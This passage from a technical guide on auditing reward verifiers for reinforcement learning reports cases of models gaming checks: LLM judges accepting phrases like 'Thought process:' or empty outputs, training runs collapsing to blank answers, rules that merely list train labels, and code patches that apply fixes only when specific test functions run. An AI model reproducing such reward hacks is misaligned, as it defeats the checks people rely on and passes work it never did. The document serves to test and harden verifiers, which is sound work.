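The right-hand column matters more to an auditor than the averages. On a set of competition mathematics problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and on none of the questions in a general benchmark. An auditor who chose the wrong probe or the wrong sample of tasks could easily miss the flaw in either judge.

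An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem either. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that accepted two thirds of the master keys, agreed closely with human graders on 500 real completions. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The real completions contained attempts at an answer, so they didn't test what the judge would do without one.

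### Why a better judge may not help

Using a larger model as the judge does not reliably reduce false positives. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts barely agreed with human graders. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low false-positive rates and agreed well with the graders, but false-positive rates rose at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted one. If so, a judge would approve whenever it could solve the problem, whatever the completion contained. They tested this by removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the completion and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, but only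 from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general reasoning benchmark. The first result fits the explanation well, but the second suggests there is another cause too. Removing the question is also impractical for many general tasks, where a judge needs it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking a majority of five verdicts, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

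Blocking the known phrases wouldn't work for long either. The researchers searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to their English master keys and tried a few on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half the questions in GSM8K.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. Multi-sub RM, which is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been trained on 160,000 graded completions. The researchers added 20,000 more, each containing only the first sentence of a model's solution and labelled as wrong. A typical addition is a statement that "to solve the problem" one must find certain quantities. The additions included none of the ten master keys.

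The retrained judge of the same size, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from training on the 160,000 ordinary completions, which alone lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1% but left the highest rate at 11.5%. The new examples seem to have helped mainly with the worst cases.

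The researchers conclude that these judges are safe to use in RLVR, but they don't report training a model against one. They tested the judges with phrases chosen in advance. A model in training produces many different completions and is rewarded for any that the judge accepts, so it may find a trigger the researchers didn't think of.

### Triggers found by search

Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for such triggers by searching each judge's own output distribution for tokens that would change its verdict from no to yes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these tokens pushed false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The researchers then trained models against the judges.

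Gupta and Joshi describe those rates as an upper bound. When they appended more realistic tokens to completions, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen or Gemma. A search can find strings that a model would almost never write on its own, and training can't reinforce a string that the model never submits.

The training runs are more worrying because nobody gave the model any triggers. Five out of ten runs on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, collapsed against a judge that answered yes or no. The model mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 training steps, and these made up 88% of the false positives. The simplest probe in an auditor's set was thus also the main hack the model discovered. The other five runs didn't collapse, so one successful training run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

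Li, Wu and Liu then hardened the judge by fine-tuning it on the tokens they had found. Over ten runs, the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, presumably because a few collapsed runs had inflated the original mean. Across two datasets, hardening prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives.

This is better evidence than an offline test because the judge faced a model that was learning from the judge's mistakes. But it comes from a single pairing of model and judge, and a fresh search found new tokens that fooled the hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Hardening seems to have made the triggers harder to find without removing them all. After each round of retraining, the auditor should run a new search as well as the old probes.

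### Agents that do nothing

For an agent that can change files or databases, the equivalent of an empty answer is to stop without taking any action. The benchmark τ-bench tests agents that have access to a company's database and deal with a simulated customer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

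The cause was a set of deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, find that the rules forbid the change and refuse. The database should therefore be unchanged at the end, so an agent that does nothing also ends with the correct database.

Zhang and colleagues later ran a similar test on the benchmark's retail tasks. They passed an empty sequence of actions through the official scoring function, which accepted it for 5 of the 115 tasks because those tasks required neither a change to the database nor any particular output. The figure is lower than in the airline test, but that doesn't mean anyone had fixed the earlier problem, because the two tests covered different tasks.

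The retail scorer worked well in other respects. When Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and corrupted one database change or made a required answer wrong, the score dropped from 1 to 0. They concluded that the scorer gave no general credit for empty work. That seems fair for the scorer as a whole, but an auditor of a training environment would still want the numbers of the five tasks.

Whether these acceptances are false positives depends on the intended result. If the task requires only that the agent make no forbidden change, an agent that does nothing passes correctly. An airline would also want the agent to answer the customer. An agent that stays silent hasn't refused the request, and it may have crashed.

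Paired tasks can distinguish an agent that declines to act only when it should from one that never acts. For example, suppose two customers make identically worded requests. One has a non-refundable ticket and the other a refundable one, but the agent can find this out only by looking up the booking. The verifier checks the final database in both cases, and an agent passes the pair only if it gets both tasks right.

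| Agent | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Accept | Reject | Fail |
| Always changes the ticket | Reject | Accept | Fail |
| Looks up the ticket and follows the rules | Accept | Accept | Pass |

The designer has to score each pair as a unit, giving credit only when the agent gets both tasks right. If the designer adds a refundable twin for every non-refundable ticket but still scores the tasks separately, an idle agent will score 50%, which is worse than the original 38%. Even with paired scoring, an agent that tosses a coin for each task will pass a quarter of the pairs.

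Paired tasks help less in training, where the algorithm usually rewards each attempt separately. An agent that does nothing would still earn full reward on the non-refundable ticket, although it would earn nothing on the paired task. The designer can reduce this reward by also requiring a message that tells the customer the change isn't possible and why. If a model judge checks that message, the judge needs its own tests with empty answers.

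### Automating the test before release

An environment's author can run most of these probes automatically before publishing. *envfuzz* (2026), by the developer hinanohart, is an early attempt at a tool for this, intended as a last check before an upload to Prime Intellect's hub. It submits an honest correct answer, an honest wrong answer and an empty one. It then runs a set of simple attacks to test whether the environment gives credit for stopping early, for formatting, for length or keywords, or for repeating information that the environment reveals.

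Several detectors examine the scores, and the tool combines their outputs s₁, s₂ and so on into a single number:

$$S = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n)$$

With this rule, two weak signals can add up to a warning. For example, if two detectors each give 0.3, S is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The tool marks an environment as hackable if S is at least 0.5 and the attacks have raised the reward by more than chance variation would explain. It can then block publication, and it also blocks publication if the check fails to run properly.

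The tool correctly classified all 12 environments in its own test set, but hinanohart built that set to exercise the attacks and warns that the result doesn't describe real environments. Testing live environments was still an unproven feature in the first version. The documentation describes the tool as a way to find exploits, not to prove their absence. Likewise, a clean result from any of the probes above doesn't prove that a verifier has no exploits.

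The test is worth running even when it finds no fault, because it takes little time or compute. Zhang and colleagues checked the scorers of three benchmarks in seconds, without calling a model. A model judge makes the test slower, but running six probes on 1,000 tasks requires only 6,000 short verdicts. That is little compute compared with a training run that fails because the model learns to answer "Thought Process:" instead of solving the tasks.

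The probes can find only gross faults. The verifier for "What is 2+2?", which looks for a "4" anywhere in the message, rejects an empty string, a colon, a stock opening phrase, a blank template and the question itself. It therefore passes every text probe in the set, but it gives full reward to "14". To find that kind of error, an auditor has to submit substantive wrong answers.

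## Testing answer matchers, proof checkers and model judges with wrong answers

A wrong answer is a useful test only if the auditor is sure it's wrong. An empty string is easy to judge, but a page of algebra that ends in a number is much harder, and few auditors have time to solve every problem again by hand. It is quicker to change the reference solution in a way that lets the auditor know the correct verdict in advance.

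### Building probes in pairs

Take an invented task: a car covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, so what is its average speed? The reference solution is 60 km/h.

| Probe | Completion | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 61 km/h | Reject |
| Changed sign | −60 km/h | Reject |
| Changed unit | 60 m/s | Reject |
| Plausible mistake | 375 km/h (150 × 2.5) | Reject |
| Right format, false content | A tidy worked solution in the required layout that ends in 62 km/h | Reject |
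| Added punctuation | 60 km/h. | Accept |
| Different notation | 60.0 km per hour | Accept |
| Converted unit | 16⅔ m/s | Accept |

A program can generate most of these wrong answers from the reference. Plausible mistakes take more work, and the best source is usually a model's own failed attempts, since they resemble what the verifier will see in training. The auditor first has to check that they are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the wrong answers Zhu and Kang collected from a model to use as false labels were in fact correct, and had been marked wrong because the references were incomplete or the comparison had failed.

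The last three rows matter as much as the first five, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives. Suppose one verifier accepts 2 of 200 wrong answers and 190 of 200 rewritten correct ones, while another accepts no wrong answers and only 60 of the rewritten correct ones. The second does better on wrong answers, but in training it would give no reward to most correct answers that are written differently from the reference.

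The written statement of the task's intent determines whether a borderline answer is correct. If the answer must be in km/h, the verifier should reject 16⅔ m/s, and if it must be a fraction in lowest terms, the verifier should reject 12/36 in place of 1/3.

A result of zero false positives also needs a sample size. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a strict symbolic verifier that made no false acceptances in 400 responses. By the "rule of three", if an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.75% of all responses. The false-positive rate is a share of incorrect responses only, so if half of the 400 had been correct, its bound would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

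These tests don't require a trained model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking the verifier directly before training, rather than training a model and then working out what it has learned to exploit.

### What four mathematics verifiers rejected

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common configurations of mathematical answer matchers by applying 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some changes preserved an answer's meaning, so any rejection was a false negative, and others altered it, so any acceptance was a false positive. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts without anyone grading an answer.

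| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Inputs that received a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade: exact match, then numerical, then symbolic | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (its default) | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

Math-Verify is a Hugging Face library, and LaTeX is the usual notation for typesetting mathematics. The paper describes the inputs as identical, but Xin scored each verifier only on the forms of answer it is said to handle, so the number of rewrites per verifier ranged from 22,953 to 31,266. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

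Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. Both of its configurations accepted ½ written in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop followed, as can happen when a model ends a sentence with its answer. Real models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often, so these percentages don't estimate how many correct answers the verifier would reject in a training run.

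The two Math-Verify configurations also gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites. An auditor therefore needs to record the library's name, version and settings.

The cascade, by contrast, was right about every equivalent rewrite it managed to judge, and fell short only because it returned no verdict on some of them. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, a correct answer earns nothing, just as it would if the cascade had wrongly rejected it, but the developer needs to fix the parser rather than the comparison.

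Tests on real model outputs also show verifiers rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) examined three popular rule-based verifiers on the outputs of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (precision), but the share of correct answers they accepted (recall) fell to 78% on a difficult dataset. Recall gets worse as models improve, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder for simple rules to parse.

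*StudyBench* (2026) reports a much lower recall of 29.65%. Its rules accepted 739 answers, and a language model then accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. This recall assumes the language model was always right, so if it was too lenient, the rules' true recall is higher. The benchmark's developers still use only the rules as a training reward, because they would rather miss correct answers than reward wrong ones, and keep the language model for evaluation.

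### An off-by-one error that always passes

Xin's wrong answers exposed one clear false positive, in the cascade. Its numerical step accepts an answer a if it is close enough to the reference b in relative terms:

$$\frac{|a-b|}{|b|} \le 10^{-4}$$

This allows an error of one part in 10,000, so whether an answer that is too large by one passes depends only on the size of the reference.

| Reference | Submitted answer | Relative error | Verdict |
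|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1,000 | about 0.1% | Reject |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | just over 0.01% | Reject |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | exactly 0.01% | Accept |
| 250,000 | 250,001 | 0.0004% | Accept |

When the correct answer is 250,000, the permitted error is 25 in either direction, so the verifier would accept 50 wrong whole numbers. That is harmless for a distance measured in metres, but if the question asks how many ways there are to arrange something, 250,001 is wrong, and off-by-one mistakes are very common in such problems.

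The cascade accepted none of the 1,081 off-by-one answers whose reference was below 10,000 and all 206 of the others. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on these probes was 16.0%, but that rate mostly reflects how many large answers Xin included. An auditor testing the cascade on school word problems might have found no errors, then approved it for a set of counting problems. Grouping the results by the size of the reference is safer. A simple fix is to compare whole-number answers exactly unless the task asks for an estimate.

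### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Tests of a proof checker need to target the formal statement, which is usually the weak point and is often a language model's translation of a problem written in ordinary language. If the translation is easier than the original problem, even a correct proof of it is a false positive, because the designer wanted a solution to the original. There is little point in submitting nearly correct proofs, since Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each proof, will reject a proof with a gap in it.

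*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives many examples of faults in formal benchmarks. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. One widely used formal translation contains only the inequality, so a proof passes without identifying the cases of equality.

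Another translation made its problem trivial. The original concerns an infinite repeating word whose smallest period is N. The translator expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and any word matches itself after a shift of zero places, so the assumption is always false. Anything follows from a false assumption, and a model could "prove" the theorem without doing any combinatorics. (The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.)

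Translation errors can also make a problem impossible. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. When a = 1, the first expression equals 2, and b = 1 makes the second equal 2 as well, since 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. In the Lean version, 1 − 4 becomes 0, so b = 1 gives 5. No other value of b gives 2 either, so the translated statement is false and the verifier will reject every honest attempt.

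Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about hazards such as division by a quantity that might be zero. For 398 findings, the software could prove that something was wrong. These include counterexamples, which show that a statement can't be proved, as well as contradictory assumptions, so 398 is not a count of false positives. About half of the 398 come from 199 axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could cite it instead of proving it. Several of the 13 versions also overlap, so the same defect can appear more than once.

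The two kinds of error push scores in opposite directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two theorem-proving models 20 problems with provably defective statements, and neither model solved any. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. When they tested models on a benchmark whose overly easy statements had been repaired, pass rates fell. Because the two errors can offset each other, a benchmark with both could have an ordinary pass rate.

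An auditor can try to derive a contradiction from the problem's assumptions alone, which is the closest equivalent to submitting an empty answer. If that works, the proof checker will accept any conclusion. The auditor can also search for a counterexample, which would show that no honest proof exists. Neither test detects that half of the question is missing. Language models can help find such omissions, but when GPT-5.2 was tested on 92 problems, it found 91% of the labelled errors with a precision of only 0.24. Roughly three out of four of its warnings were false alarms, so a person still has to compare the formal problem with the original question.

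The software around the kernel needs testing too. Because of a bug, older versions of Lean could report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked, and at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version and checking which axioms each accepted proof relies on.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

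Some verifiers check only a proxy for the correct answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a logic benchmark in which each task describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains and checks the resulting labels. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

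Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "trains with a red car go east" passes, but so does the statement "train0 is eastbound", which only repeats a label from the prompt. Models sometimes submitted lists of such statements. In other cases they wrote what looked like a general rule, but its condition listed individual cars by name.

Helff and colleagues detect both by renaming every train and car, without changing the colours or other attributes, and applying the same submission to the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, but "Train0 is eastbound" fails because there is no longer a train0. A submission counts as a shortcut if it passes the original task and fails the renamed one. Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic perturbation testing because the two tasks have the same logical structure.

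They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts, all tasks | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Hardest tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
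| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | 0 | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

The shortcuts would have put GPT-5 nano ahead of GPT-5 on the hardest tasks. The verifier that checks only labels would accept about 77% of nano's submissions and about 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 actually solved half the tasks and nano almost none.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in the models trained without it, which included GPT-4.5 and the chat version of GPT-5. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its models, so the researchers presume which of them had RLVR. Two of the three OLMo models had RLVR and took no shortcuts. The two 32B OLMo models make a more informative comparison, because version 3.1 was trained with RLVR for longer and took 13 shortcuts, while the earlier version took none.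 Difficulty also matters. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the easier half of the benchmark and 458 in the harder half.

A training experiment provides better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each. The first copy earned reward when its rule gave the right labels on the original trains, and the second when its rule also worked after the renaming. In the first run, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250, when the renamed score levelled off while the original score kept climbing. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that goes up to 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, so the verifier probably caused the shortcuts, though this is a single pair of runs on one small model and one kind of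 puzzle.

The renaming test catches only answers that depend on names. A long rule that described each eastbound train by its own combination of colours and loads would pass, though it would explain no more than a list of their names. An auditor who knows the intended rule could catch such a rule by generating new trains and checking whether it labels them correctly.

### Comparing rules with model judges

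A model judge should accept some of the correct answers that a rigid rule rejects, but it can also accept many wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Model judge | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

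The judge was worse in both columns and misgraded about half the answers. The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate its error rates. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were wrong. The judge accepted 168 of the wrong answers, which gives a false-positive rate of at least 40%.

Stronger judges do much better on easy comparisons. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers to Korean university-entrance questions, many of which have whole-number solutions that a program can also check. The program extracted an answer from 70,431 attempts, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 99.31% of them. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 351 answers and wrongly rejected 132. However, the program couldn't extract an answer from about a quarter of the attempts, and a judge is probably most likely to make mistakes on those.

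The same model was much less reliable when it had to judge reasoning. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 graded 48 proofs, written by a weaker model, of two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted seven, an accuracy of 85%, but if these verdicts had been training rewards, every reward would have gone to a wrong proof. Supplying a correct solution or taking a majority of five verdicts didn't solve the problem.

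Both rule-based and model-based verifiers can err in either direction. The train benchmark's verifier is a rule, and it accepted hundreds of shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe a learned reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. An audit therefore has to test any verifier for both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

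### A weak judge or an incomplete rubric

When a judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, a bad answer can earn a high reward because the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, or because the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

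In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, set the rewards in one run, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, set them in another. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect the rewards. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any difference between the judge's grades and the panel's had to come from the judging.

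Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, measured against the panel's majority verdict. On science criteria, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

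| Judge used in training | Medical: new credits that were wrong | Science: new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that wrongly credits 10.3% of criteria can easily have 39% of its new credits wrong, because the first figure is a share of all criteria and the second is a share of new credits only. In a hypothetical case, if a judge credited 300 of 1,000 criteria and 103 of those credits were wrong, the errors would make up 10.3% of all criteria but 34% of the credits.

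Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest that the model's answers got worse. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. The rise from 39% to 65% could still partly mean that the model had run out of real improvements, so that mistakes made up more of what was left.

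The panel also consists of language models, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly uses a single stronger judge, and counts the criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger one rejects. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting known biases in the judge. They can then see when a model starts to exploit a bias, although a planted bias may not behave like a natural one.

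Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits into three types, which are a good guide to writing probes. An invented example of a criterion is "The answer tells the patient to stop taking the drug and to see a doctor within 24 hours."

| Type of error | Share | A probe that should earn no credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It tells the patient to stop taking the drug but doesn't mention a doctor |
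| The judge fills in something the answer never states | 34.6% | It calls the symptoms dangerous but gives no instructions |
| The answer is on the right topic but too imprecise | 29.4% | It recommends discussing medicines with a health professional at some point |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so the same set of probes should work for both.

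Running a panel of three frontier models throughout training is expensive. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric along with the question and sample ten answers. Then they measure how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in its prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\,\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

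Each ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its contribution is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the model already answers much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving midway through training, about when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. There was only one run per setting, so it is too early to rely on the gap as a stopping rule. The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric, because a model could close it by learning the rubric's mistakes.

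To look for that second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

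The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded them for making true claims or avoiding something undesirable. A model can score well under such a rubric by writing more, and the answers did become longer and contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain a model with a rebalanced rubric.

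Before training, an auditor can add a false statement or several paragraphs of irrelevant advice to a good answer and see whether the score falls. If the score stays the same, the auditor should read the rubric before concluding that the judge is faulty, because even a perfect judge would give the spoiled answer full marks if no criterion penalises the addition.

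## Testing whether wrong programs pass the tests

Most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. Unit tests check only a few of them, so a wrong program earns full reward if it gives the correct output for those few.

In a hypothetical task, a model must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value in sorted order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The verifier runs three tests.

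| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| [4] | 4 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 |
| [10, 20, 30, 40, 50] | 30 |

A model submits this program:

```
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The program returns the element in the middle position without sorting the list. It passes all three tests because their lists are already in order, but for [3, 1, 2] it returns 1 instead of 2. Adding that list to the tests would catch this program, but not one that sorts the list but fails to average the two middle elements when the length is even. That program returns 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

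Developers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Here a single test gives 100% coverage, because the function has only one line. Low coverage shows that some of the code is untested, but tests that run every line can still pass a wrong program.

### What happened when HumanEval got more tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar mistake in a real completion. ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program still passed every test for that problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks.

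HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus that raised the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and the tool made many more by altering them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The tool got the expected results by running the reference solution on each input, then compared them with the output of the model's program. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed were wrong.

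This method relies on correct reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. One that checked dates rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all the references before using them.

They also looked for small sets of tests that would work almost as well as the full set. The result depended on how they chose the tests:

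| Tests chosen to | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same branches of the code as the full set | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Catch wrong programs written by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| (Full set) | 764 | 76.2% |

A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one small deliberate bug, such as "<" in place of "≤". Mutants were a better guide than test coverage, but real mistakes by other models were better still, so an auditor who has wrong programs from models should use them.

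### Tests written for one patch

SWE-bench is a benchmark for repairing existing software, built from real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers selected the 500 tasks in its widely used subset, SWE-bench Verified. The model reads an issue and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The verifier then runs tests that came with the original developer's patch.

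That developer wanted to check one patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that this is a different job from separating all correct patches from all wrong ones. In one of their examples, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the reference patch converts it first. The original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

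Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for lines that the patch affected but the existing tests never ran. Then a model wrote patches with subtle faults, and three models voted on whether each one behaved differently from the reference. The tool added tests to reject the faulty patches that had passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

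Whether all these patches are wrong depends partly on what the designer wanted. The Django request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A careful developer would probably handle them, but someone could reasonably argue that the 25 patches fulfilled the request.

SWE-bench also skips some existing tests. It runs only the test files that the original developer changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something covered by another file. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. Running the full set is probably the easiest improvement available, since nobody has to write new tests.

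### The audit loop

An auditor can look for accepted wrong patches before any training run. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the tests on the unmodified code, which should fail, and on the reference solution, which should pass. If the unmodified code passes, an empty patch will earn full reward. If the reference fails, the task or its setup is broken. Repeating the runs will expose tests that pass or fail at random.
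2. Generate wrong patches. An attacker model can write them after reading the issue and the tests, and the auditor can add others by planting small bugs in the reference.
3. Run each patch in the task's container, an isolated copy of the software environment with the right versions installed. As with the earlier probes, use the code that computes the training reward, and record errors, such as a patch that fails to apply, separately.
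4. Check independently that each accepted patch is wrong.
5. Give the attacker the logs from its failed patches and let it try again, for a fixed number of rounds.

An attacker can often get past the tests on more tasks if it is allowed repeated attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the attacker got patches past the tests on nine tasks (18.4%) with a single attempt and on 14 (28.5%) with repeated attempts. But an attacker that learns from the logs what the tests expect may also end up writing the correct fix, so step 4 has to follow every round.

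### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Those figures come from the first version of Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan has since corrected them, and the correction shows why step 4 matters.

The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix should pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It wrote 127 patches for $1.43. Twenty-five passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks, and the first version counted all 14 as hackable. Some patches were blatant hacks. One applied its fix only when it detected particular test functions running, and another worked only for the file names in the test.

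For the corrected version, Rajan compared each accepted patch with the reference. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had submitted the correct fix, either word for word or with a trivial change. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote scripts that ran the remaining 20 patches and the reference on 6 to 12 inputs per task. Eighteen of these patches, across 11 tasks, differed from the reference on at least one input.

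Even that count depends on what makes a patch wrong. The same 25 patches support four different rates:

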